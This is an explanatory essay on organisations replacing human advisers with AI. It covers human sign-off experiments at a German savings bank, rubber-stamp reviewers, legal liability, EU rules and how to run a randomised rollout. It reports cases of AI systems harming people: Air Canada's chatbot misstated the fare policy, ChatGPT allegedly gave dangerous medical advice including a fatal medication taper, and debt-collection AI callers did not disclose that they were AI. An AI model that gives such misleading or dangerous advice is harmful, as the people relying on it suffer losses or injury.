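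Her history stays with her doctor, and the chatbot has only what she thinks to mention. No one has set limits on what it may advise. No one has a duty to follow up either, because her doctor doesn't know she received advice and she may never tell the chatbot how it turned out. She can still ring the doctor, which gives her a better way back than many customers of a closed bank branch have, but she has to recognise for herself that the advice has failed.

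Such switches tend to be gradual. A client might ask a chatbot to explain a letter from her pension fund, then ask whether to accept the offer in it, and a year later she has stopped calling her adviser. The adviser notices only that she has gone quiet. He also gets a distorted view of chatbots, because clients who left for one have a reason to come back only if they got into trouble. The chatbot's makers can study the conversations but seldom the results. Nobody in this arrangement can count the errors, so the calculation for 100 or 500 clean cases can't be done.

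Advisers can repair some of this by asking clients, preferably without scolding them, whether they have consulted a chatbot and what it recommended, and by giving them copies of their records to work from. Clients can ask much the same questions that Nonalgorithmic suggests for automated prescriptions, such as whether a person will look at the request and what information the system can see. These habits depend on the bank still having human advisers. If enough clients stop seeing their advisers, the bank will close the branch, and clients who never switched will lose their adviser too.

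## Human sign-off, blame and redress

Utah's acne pilot uses physicians' approval as a temporary stage, but an organisation can also make human sign-off permanent. Under human sign-off, a person reviews the machine's advice and has the final say before the client sees it. This person might improve the advice, make clients more willing to follow it, or give them somebody to hold responsible when it goes wrong. An organisation can easily get one of these benefits without the others.

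### The savings-bank experiment

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The experiment tested whether giving a banker the final say changed the quality of AI advice and how customers responded. The researchers trained an AI to predict which borrowers would default, and its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans held back for testing.

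Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could change both answers. One loan from each round counted towards their pay, and a correct recommendation on it earned €10. After the bankers saw the AI's ratings, their recommendations still differed from the AI's 30% of the time, so they weren't simply copying it.

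The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's (p = 0.23), and Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. The reported figures imply a range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so any loss was modest at most, and there is no evidence of an improvement.

In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each customer was randomly assigned one kind of adviser. For each of ten loans, customers decided whether to invest €100 or keep it, once before receiving advice and once after. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions, chosen at random.

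| Adviser described to the customer | Advice the customer received | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI's own advice | 45 |
| Banker working with AI | Joint advice | 42 |
| Banker | The same joint advice | 43 |

For each loan, the joint advice was the advice bankers gave most often after seeing the AI's rating, so it was probably steadier than any single banker's. Customers, however, read that it came from one banker. The AI and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans.

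On the four loans where the two kinds of advice were identical, customers followed 79% of the recommendations from a banker working with AI and 68% of those from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the share of recommendations followed by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points on the riskier loans and 9.4 points on the others, where it could be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, the 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 9 points, so the larger increase on riskier loans could also be due to chance.

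Yang and colleagues also estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. This probably overstates the gain in euros, because they analysed the logarithm of the payoff, which gives total losses enormous weight. If defaulted loans paid back nothing, avoiding default on one loan in twelve would be enough to produce the 45% estimate but would be worth only about €8 for every €100 at stake.

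### Reassurance

Customers seem to have followed the joint advice because a banker was involved, not because they thought two advisers would catch each other's mistakes. If they had been relying on that second check, they should have followed the advice less when they believed it came from a banker alone. Instead they followed it about 5 points more, a difference that could easily be chance.

In a 2024 follow-up experiment that tested the explanation more directly, Yang and colleagues gave 87 people online the same advice, described as coming either from an AI or from a banker working with AI. Everyone was told that the advice was right about 70% of the time. People followed 71% of the recommendations when a banker was involved and 65% when one wasn't, a gap of about 7 points after adjustment. Before learning who their adviser was, they had guessed that an AI would be right about 70% of the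 time and that a banker would do worse, so a belief that bankers are more accurate can't explain the difference.

Emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the adviser, explains it better. Among people who were unsure of their own first decisions, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed more of the advice. But participants rated their trust after they had decided, so following the advice may instead have raised their trust. The result still fits the behaviour of the Vanguard clients, who were less likely to quit an algorithm-run service when they had a good human adviser.

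A person may lose a little trust by admitting that she uses a machine. In *Second-order trust in algorithms*, Taguchi, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) had 1,011 American workers read about a business leader who took advice from either a person or software. The workers had slightly less emotional trust in the leader who used software, but there was no clear difference in how competent they thought the leader was. The kind of adviser accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in emotional trust, so a bank risks little trust by disclosing that its bankers use AI.

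### Lending persuasive force to bad advice

If customers follow signed-off advice because it feels safer, they will probably follow it more when it is wrong as well. Suppose that sign-off makes customers follow an extra share $s$ of recommendations, whether or not these are right, and that a share $a$ of the recommendations is right. In a choice between two options, customers gain $s \times a$ correct decisions and lose $s \times (1-a)$, so

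$$\text{change in share of correct decisions} = s\,(2a - 1)$$

The table uses the 15.5 points from the savings bank for $s$.

| Share of advice that is right | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 90% | +12.4 points |
| 70% | +6.2 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −6.2 points |

The advice in the experiment was right 70% of the time, so customers benefited from following more of it. Yang and colleagues warn that where the AI is unreliable, a banker's involvement could lead customers to trust bad advice they would otherwise have discounted. They didn't test this, and customers might spot terrible advice even if a banker had signed it. But a banker's reassurance seems to work best on people who are unsure of their own judgement, and those people are the least able to spot bad advice.

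### When a human's final say improves the result

The bankers had no clear effect on the quality of the AI's advice, but much larger collections of experiments show when a human is likely to improve or worsen an AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The same researchers did a similar analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers and uses AI agents to find and read them.

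The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the human and the AI together did better than the alternative.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The human or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI generally helped people, but people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall shortfall when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. The 2026 figure does not support this, although it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments also measured the AI alone. The researchers' checks on their AI agents were also small.

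The average combines two kinds of case with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the human and AI together did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same AI accuracy and set-up for different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
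|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who know a task well also seem to be good at telling when to overrule the AI, while people who are barely better than guessing seem to overrule it at the wrong moments. This is a problem for sign-off, because an organisation usually replaces an adviser with a program when it believes the program is better, and when the program is better, giving a human the final say tends to lower average accuracy.

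These comparisons somewhat understate the human's contribution. The benchmark is whichever of the two did better in each experiment, and an organisation often doesn't know in advance which will do better. Average accuracy also counts every error equally. A hospital might accept five slightly worse choices of acne cream if its physicians also stopped one prescription that would have harmed a pregnant patient.

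It seems more promising to give the human and the program the parts of the job that each does better. The 2026 analysis found better results where humans and AI handled different subtasks, although those studies may have differed in other ways too. A bank could leave default predictions to the program and have the banker ask whether the client can afford to lose the money. She would then add information that the program doesn't have, which is more useful than a second opinion on the same seven facts about a borrower.

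### The reviewer who approves everything

If a banker approves every recommendation without reading it, the advice is only as good as the program's. Clients will probably still follow it more than they would follow the program alone, because the customers in the German experiment knew their banker only from a written description, which would fit this banker too. The bank also still has someone to take the blame for bad advice. But the client loses the banker's review, the only part of sign-off that could have protected them.

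A conscientious reviewer can easily end up approving everything the program recommends. If the program is right 99% of the time, she will be too, and her record will look better than that of a careful colleague who sometimes overrules good advice. A quota may leave her little time to check, since 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day allow 72 seconds each. Good software can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

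How often a reviewer agrees with the program doesn't show whether she is checking, because she would agree 100% of the time if the program made no errors or if she approved everything without reading it. The bank can test her by planting known errors in her queue and stopping them before they reach a client. If she approves all of 20 planted errors, the bank can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 14% of errors of that kind. It should also plant some good recommendations that look odd, because otherwise she may learn to pass the test by rejecting anything unusual.

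Unlike this reviewer, the German bankers gave their own answer first, saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, and earned money for being right. A bank that copies only the label "reviewed by a banker" therefore can't cite the experiment as evidence that its reviews preserve quality. If its reviewers miss almost all the errors planted to test them, the bank should stop using the label, because customers will be reassured by a check that isn't happening.

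### Who gets the blame

People seem to hold the human adviser to account even when a machine shares the work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning a semester with an academic adviser. For about half of them, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. The mistake was then found by the adviser himself in a rule book, by an AI he had called on, or by an AI that monitored the conversation. Everybody ended up with a valid schedule. The table shows how willing people were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

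| AI's role | Adviser made no mistake | Adviser missed the invalid course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Checked when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| Monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

People trusted the adviser less after his mistake, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. Their trust in him appears to have fallen less when an AI was involved, perhaps because they saw a safeguard, but Kim and colleagues' tests didn't detect a difference between the three arrangements. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

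Kim and colleagues conclude that people continue to hold the human responsible, but they infer this from the trust ratings and never asked anyone who was to blame. The AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show whom people would blame if it had misled the adviser. In addition, the AI checked the human, which is the reverse of sign-off. Yang and colleagues did ask about responsibility in their online experiment. People were about 14 points more likely to assign some of it to the adviser when a banker was involved, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants in Prahl's experiments were more willing to fault an adviser after a machine had replaced a human.

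Blaming the banker who signed a recommendation helps clients only if it leads to a correction or compensation. A junior banker who signs 400 a day can provide neither. An organisation that wants meaningful sign-off should hold her responsible for how she reviews recommendations, and should itself remain responsible for the quality of the program, her workload and any losses.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

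The best-known ruling on an organisation's responsibility for a chatbot's advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and got no refund, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

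The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that relying on the information was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, saying that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

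Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying in part on contract terms that it never produced. But any organisation that puts an automated adviser on its own website would struggle to argue that the reasoning doesn't apply to it. Having an employee approve the chatbot's answers might have prevented the error, but the airline would still have been responsible.

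Few victims of bad advice will have a case as clear as Moffatt's. He had a screenshot, the airline had a written rule that contradicted the chatbot, and anyone could calculate the loss. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises a client to move her pension into shares, which then fall by 30%. The advice may have been reasonable, and she would have to show both that it was careless and what she would otherwise have done. Moffatt also waited 15 months from the first application to the ruling. An organisation that means to offer redress should let clients download their conversations and should settle obvious mistakes without making people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

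Blanchard and colleagues read the Moffatt ruling as a sign that warning users a chatbot can make mistakes gives an organisation limited legal protection. They also note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI made up, treating these as failures of professional checking rather than excusable faults in a tool. A professional who signs off machine advice without reading it may therefore put both herself and her client at risk.

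### Lawsuits over advice from ChatGPT

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy. Responsibility is harder to assign when a general chatbot gives medical advice, because no clinic provides the chatbot. On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed separate suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that large passages of the suits are identical.

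The states rely on consumer-protection law. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and works with outside experts who review the chatbot's behaviour. All the incidents may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

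A claim of this kind concerns what the company told the public, so a state can bring it without showing that a particular answer injured a particular patient. Private claimants have to show that link. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers another. Both accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

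If courts accept that argument, the makers of general chatbots could face some of a doctor's duties, and might therefore refuse medical questions or refer risky ones to a clinician. If courts reject it, a patient who swaps her doctor for a chatbot may unknowingly give up the protection of a professional's licence. A hospital that offers its own chatbot differs because it already has a duty of care to its patients.

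### European duties

European law covers sign-off more directly, but mostly for decisions rather than advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company may use them if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

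A client who receives a fund recommendation and makes up her own mind usually falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision is hers. That changes when the person receiving the advice follows it automatically. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

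The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. As Yang and colleagues note, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop the system. Recommending a fund isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so these duties don't apply to many automated advisers. Article 50 still requires a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

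The AI Act became law in August 2024, with most of its remaining duties due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and loosening the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. As of December 2026, an organisation should therefore check which date and wording apply to its system.

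Neither law guarantees compensation for bad advice. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim for injuries that a defect causes. This could help a patient harmed by a faulty medical app, but not a saver who has only lost money, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

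### A right to a human adviser

For ordinary advice, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives clients a right to get their advice from a person, to have a person approve a machine's advice, or to reach a person when something seems wrong. A separate EU directive on financial services sold at a distance comes closer. Since June 2026, it has required countries to let consumers who deal with an automated adviser or chatbot ask for a human before they sign a contract. However, that person's job is to explain the contract, and some products have their own rules instead.

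The best argument for such a right is that some people can't get good advice from a machine even when the machine could give it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, members of the public left important facts out of their conversations with chatbots, and a human adviser might have asked for them. Others need reassurance before they will act on sound advice. Clients also need someone with the authority to correct mistakes, and the market may not provide such a person. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew face-to-face advisers from its less wealthy customers, who are less able to pay for advice elsewhere.

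However, human advisers are expensive and sometimes worse than automated ones. A rule that every acne patient must see a dermatologist would not help much where there are no dermatologists, and it would take away a $4.99 service that might have helped. Clients may also choose a human for comfort and get less accurate advice. A company can technically honour a right to a human adviser by offering a phone line with a two-hour queue, staffed by people who read out the program's advice.

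The cost depends heavily on whether the law gives clients a right to have a person approve every recommendation or a right to speak to one on request. Suppose a bank's app sends each of its 10,000 clients one recommendation a month. If a banker spent five minutes approving each one, the work would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs. If 5% of clients instead asked for an hour with a banker each year, it would take 500 hours, less than a third of one job. Those hours would go to clients who had a reason to ask, and the banker could collect facts that the app had missed.

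The case for a right to reach a person on request is much stronger than the case for a right to have a person approve everything. The right is worth having only if it leads to someone who can see the information the program used, change the advice and start a claim for compensation. It can't replace testing the program, because clients who don't realise that their advice is bad won't ask for a person. For steps that a client can't undo, such as transferring a pension, there is a good case for having the bank arrange the conversation without waiting for the client to ask.

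## What an organisation can conclude from such experiments

Suppose the head of a bank's advice service has read about Prahl's experiments and wants to replace 200 advisers with an app. She might argue as follows:

1. People in the laboratory kept using a machine's advice after it replaced a human's.
2. The bank's staff and clients resemble those people.
3. People who keep using advice are making good decisions.
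4. Replacing the advisers is therefore safe.

The experiments support the first step fairly well, though small groups limit how much they can show. The other steps are much weaker.

### What a small experiment can detect

In the hospital task, people gave a program's advice slightly more weight if it had replaced a surgeon than if it had replaced another program, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Whether the bank can conclude from this that replacing a human doesn't affect use depends on the experiment's statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

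Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. The weights in these two groups had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the difference of 0.066 was about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs this many people in each of two equal groups:

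$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table uses 75 people per group, roughly the size of Prahl's groups.

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group for an 80% chance | Chance of detection with 75 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 45% |
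| 0.5 | 63 | 86% |

An experiment of this size would therefore miss a real effect of 0.3 more than half the time. Prahl's figures are compatible with anything from almost no change to a rise of about 0.14 in the weight of advice. The bank can't conclude that use stays the same, but a collapse in average use looks unlikely, at least in a task like this one where most of the advice was good.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 75 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.32 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.3, all significant estimates in the right direction will be too large, averaging about 0.44. After an error, the program lost more influence if it had replaced a surgeon, by about 0.46 standard deviations. That effect may well be real, but a larger experiment would probably find a smaller one.

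### How staff and clients differ from the participants

Online participants had no job to lose and knew little about surgical supplies, so they had little reason to resist the program. Professionals would probably use it less, especially if they thought it was there to replace them. Prahl cites research suggesting that forecasters can see using a support system as an admission that their own judgement is poor, and that workers sometimes deliberately misuse technology they believe is meant to take their jobs.

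Some field evidence on professionals comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training provide much of the primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a 2025 trial that randomly gave 52 of 103 officers an AI tool that read their notes and offered advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert because something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. The panel rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The trial didn't replace any officers, so it doesn't show how much less they would use the tool if they feared for their jobs.

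Experience also affects how much people gain from a machine. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Less experienced agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. Experiments on novices will therefore tend to overstate how useful machine advice would be to experienced staff.

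Prahl's experiment presented the surgeon only in a paragraph of text, which Prahl calls a very conservative comparison of humans and machines. People who lost a colleague of ten years would probably feel worse about the program than his participants did. It is harder to predict how much they would use it, because resentment would reduce use and having no one else to ask would increase it. None of the field experiments described here removed an adviser whom people had known for years.

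Prahl's program also supplied only a number. A chatbot would probably influence people more, including when it is wrong, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest, but it can also annoy them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024. An AI agent handled the standard chats of a randomly chosen group of workers, who supervised it, while the other workers handled every chat themselves. Customers rated the standard chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI took them on, but they were no more likely to come back within a week with the same problem, so the AI apparently solved as many problems as people did. Newer systems may be more pleasant to deal with, and solving a delivery problem is different from advising on a pension.

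Most clients also lack the instant feedback that Prahl's participants received. Without it, they would probably abandon a bad program more slowly and react less sharply to any one error. Prahl suggests that feedback may also have made the machine's early lead fade sooner than it would at work. The field trials described here didn't vary feedback, so the best evidence on its effects comes from the laboratory.

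Prahl's experiment was meant to take about 45 minutes, and some effects of replacing people take months to appear. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used AI callers to chase late payments. Each month the lender set aside a random 10% of its larger new overdue debts. AI called half of these borrowers until humans took over on day six, and humans called the rest throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans had. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, after humans took over, but barely shrank further over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

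A 45-minute experiment can't reveal harm of this kind. But the AI callers dated from about 2021, and a debt collector asks people for money, while an adviser is supposed to help them. Results also differ between companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments at a loan-collection firm, where AI callers that didn't disclose they were AI collected 49% to 94% more than human callers when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. The bank therefore can't assume either that its clients' reactions will improve over time or that they will worsen.

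### Use, satisfaction and good decisions

The Kenyan trial shows why continued use is weak evidence of good decisions. Officers with the AI tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. The two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so patients may have benefited, but the trial didn't establish that they did.

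The expert panel also judged 71.6% of the officers' responses to red alerts to be unjustified. Since most of the advice was good and officers seldom followed it fully, most of the unjustified responses probably reflected under-reliance. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study in African primary care, suggests that even frequent use may achieve little. Its figures imply that clinicians changed their notes in about two-thirds of encounters, but only 12.1% of these changes fully removed a risk in the original notes. Many of the notes presumably contained no risk to remove, but a count of changes would still be a poor measure of safety.

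Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. Kenyan patients were equally satisfied whether or not their officer had the AI tool. At Alibaba, ratings of the standard chats fell, but the average across all chats didn't change detectably. The standard chats made up only 5.8% of the total, and workers who had handed them over gave more attention to their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.09 points. A bank that monitored only its average rating could similarly miss a fall in ratings from clients who had lost their adviser.

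### From good decisions to safety

Even if the bank's clients keep using the app and usually decide well, the app could do rare but serious harm, which few experiments are large enough to detect. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients and recorded 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths. No reviewer attributed any of these to the AI, but Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

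The field evidence is also mostly about other kinds of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) identified three field experiments, all of which involved relatively simple tasks and found productivity gains. Higher productivity doesn't establish that clients receive good advice, or that anyone has taken over the human adviser's other duties. The savings-bank experiment in Germany did study real customers and financial advice, but each customer made only ten decisions and none lost a familiar adviser.

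The head of the advice service can conclude only that many people will probably use the app's advice at first, even if they think less of it than of a human's. That is a good reason to run a trial, but not to dismiss 200 advisers.

### How well experiments support common recommendations

| Recommendation | Support | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Track decisions and not satisfaction | Experiments support tracking decisions | Whether tracking leads to better advice |
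| Keep a human route | Experiments suggest it | A trial that randomly gives some clients a route and others none |
| Warn people about early errors | Experiments suggest it | A test of such a warning when a machine replaces a human |
| Announce the reason for the change | Judgement | Any replacement experiment that varies the reason |

Tracking decisions has the best support, because opinions, use and results did not match in either the laboratory or the field. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because ratings at Alibaba showed a dislike of the AI agent that the number of repeat contacts did not.

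The evidence for letting people reach a human also suggests that they need to reach one early. When Alibaba's workers stepped into a chat on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by people. When workers took over only after the software had detected a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points higher. Workers also sent fewer messages in these late takeovers, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost. But the takeovers were not randomly assigned, so the late ones may have involved customers who would have been unhappy anyway. The debt-collection experiment also gives some support, since human callers recovered most of what the AI had failed to collect.

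An organisation that lets clients choose a human adviser should be careful about what it infers from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on a large hiring experiment, in which job applicants can choose a human or an AI interviewer. In the model, if the employer treats the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants do worse than they would if interviewers were assigned at random. A bank should therefore not take into account a client's request for a human adviser when it decides how much to lend them.

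Warning people about early errors is a reasonable response to the sharp fall in use in the hospital task, but the refugee task showed no such fall. Describing the app's particular weaknesses would probably work better than a general warning.

No replacement experiment described here tested the effect of giving a reason for the replacement. Prahl gave everyone the same explanation, so he couldn't compare explanations. Openness may also put people off. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an AI caller selling loan renewals was 80% less successful when it began by disclosing that it was a machine. That experiment tested disclosure of the caller's identity, not of the reason for using it. The case for telling staff and clients the real reason rests mainly on honesty, whether or not the explanation increases use.

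### A randomised rollout

An organisation can learn much more from its own staff and clients if it doesn't replace every adviser at once. Staff predictions are a poor substitute for a trial. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel at PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm. About 60% of the firm's recruiters expected AI to conduct worse interviews than people. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. About 80% of those given a choice chose the AI.

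A bank with 60 branches could draw lots to decide when each one changes to the app.

| Branches | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Human adviser | App | App |
| 20 | Human adviser | Human adviser | App |
| 20 | Human adviser | Human adviser | Human adviser |

In any month after the third, the bank can compare branches that have changed with branches that haven't. The bank draws lots because enthusiastic managers would otherwise volunteer first, and their branches might do well with any new system. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* studied a company that gave its agents an AI tool on different dates, and checked whether an agent's characteristics predicted the date. The bank can make the same check on its branches.

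The last 20 branches should keep their advisers until the trial ends. Alibaba extended its AI agent to all workers the day after its 17-day trial, which removed the comparison group, so it could not learn whether customers would get used to the agent. The lender in China instead kept assigning a random share of new debts every month so it could keep comparing AI with people. Whenever it upgraded its AI callers, it also ran the old and new versions side by side at random. A bank should do the same if its app changes during the trial.

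#### How many branches and clients

Clients of one branch share an adviser and a neighbourhood, so they resemble one another and provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. If the bank studies $m$ clients per branch, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between branches, it has to multiply the required number of clients by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

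Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05 and the bank studies 20 clients per branch. The multiplier is 1.95, so detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 341 clients per group instead of 175. That is 18 branches per group, so 20 would be enough. A pilot with 200 clients in each of two branches would provide only as much information as about 37 unrelated clients. Complaints need larger samples because they are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% of clients to 2%, the bank would need about 2,300 clients per group before allowing for differences between branches.

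#### What to measure

To measure correct reliance, the bank can calculate the switch and hold rates for a random sample of clients who make their own choice before getting advice. It should do this in the branches with human advisers too. Someone also has to determine what good advice would have been. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate AI support at two Nigerian clinics. The bank could have independent financial planners review a sample of cases without knowing which kind of adviser each client had.

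The bank should measure outcomes such as fees, avoidable losses and missed tax relief for at least a year. It should record complaints and also telephone some clients who haven't complained. It should measure staff time too. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that, in the hiring experiment, technical problems disrupted about 7% of AI interviews and recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

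#### Comparing the right people

The bank should compare all clients of the branches that changed with all clients of those that didn't, including people who refused the app or left. If it compares only the clients who used the app with those who saw a person, it may mistake a difference between the clients for a difference between the advisers. A small version of this problem arose at the Chinese lender. When an upgrade helped the AI collect more in the first five days, human callers collected less on day six because the borrowers left to them were harder to persuade, not because the callers had become worse at their jobs.

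Assigning whole branches also helps keep the groups apart. In Kenya, officers with and without the AI tool worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave access to some officers who were not meant to have it. Such mixing usually makes a real effect look smaller.

Before the first branch changes, the bank should write down its main measures, how it will analyse them and what result would make it stop. It could publish this plan, as researchers often do, to make it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, publicly registered the three groups in their hiring experiment.

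A hospital with one supply manager can randomise forecasts instead of branches. If she orders 40 kinds of supplies each month, the hospital could draw lots for each kind to decide whether she sees the surgeon's forecast or the program's. After a few months, it would know which forecasts led to better orders and whether she could tell when to overrule them. It still wouldn't know how she would manage once the surgeon had left, because during the trial she could always ask him.
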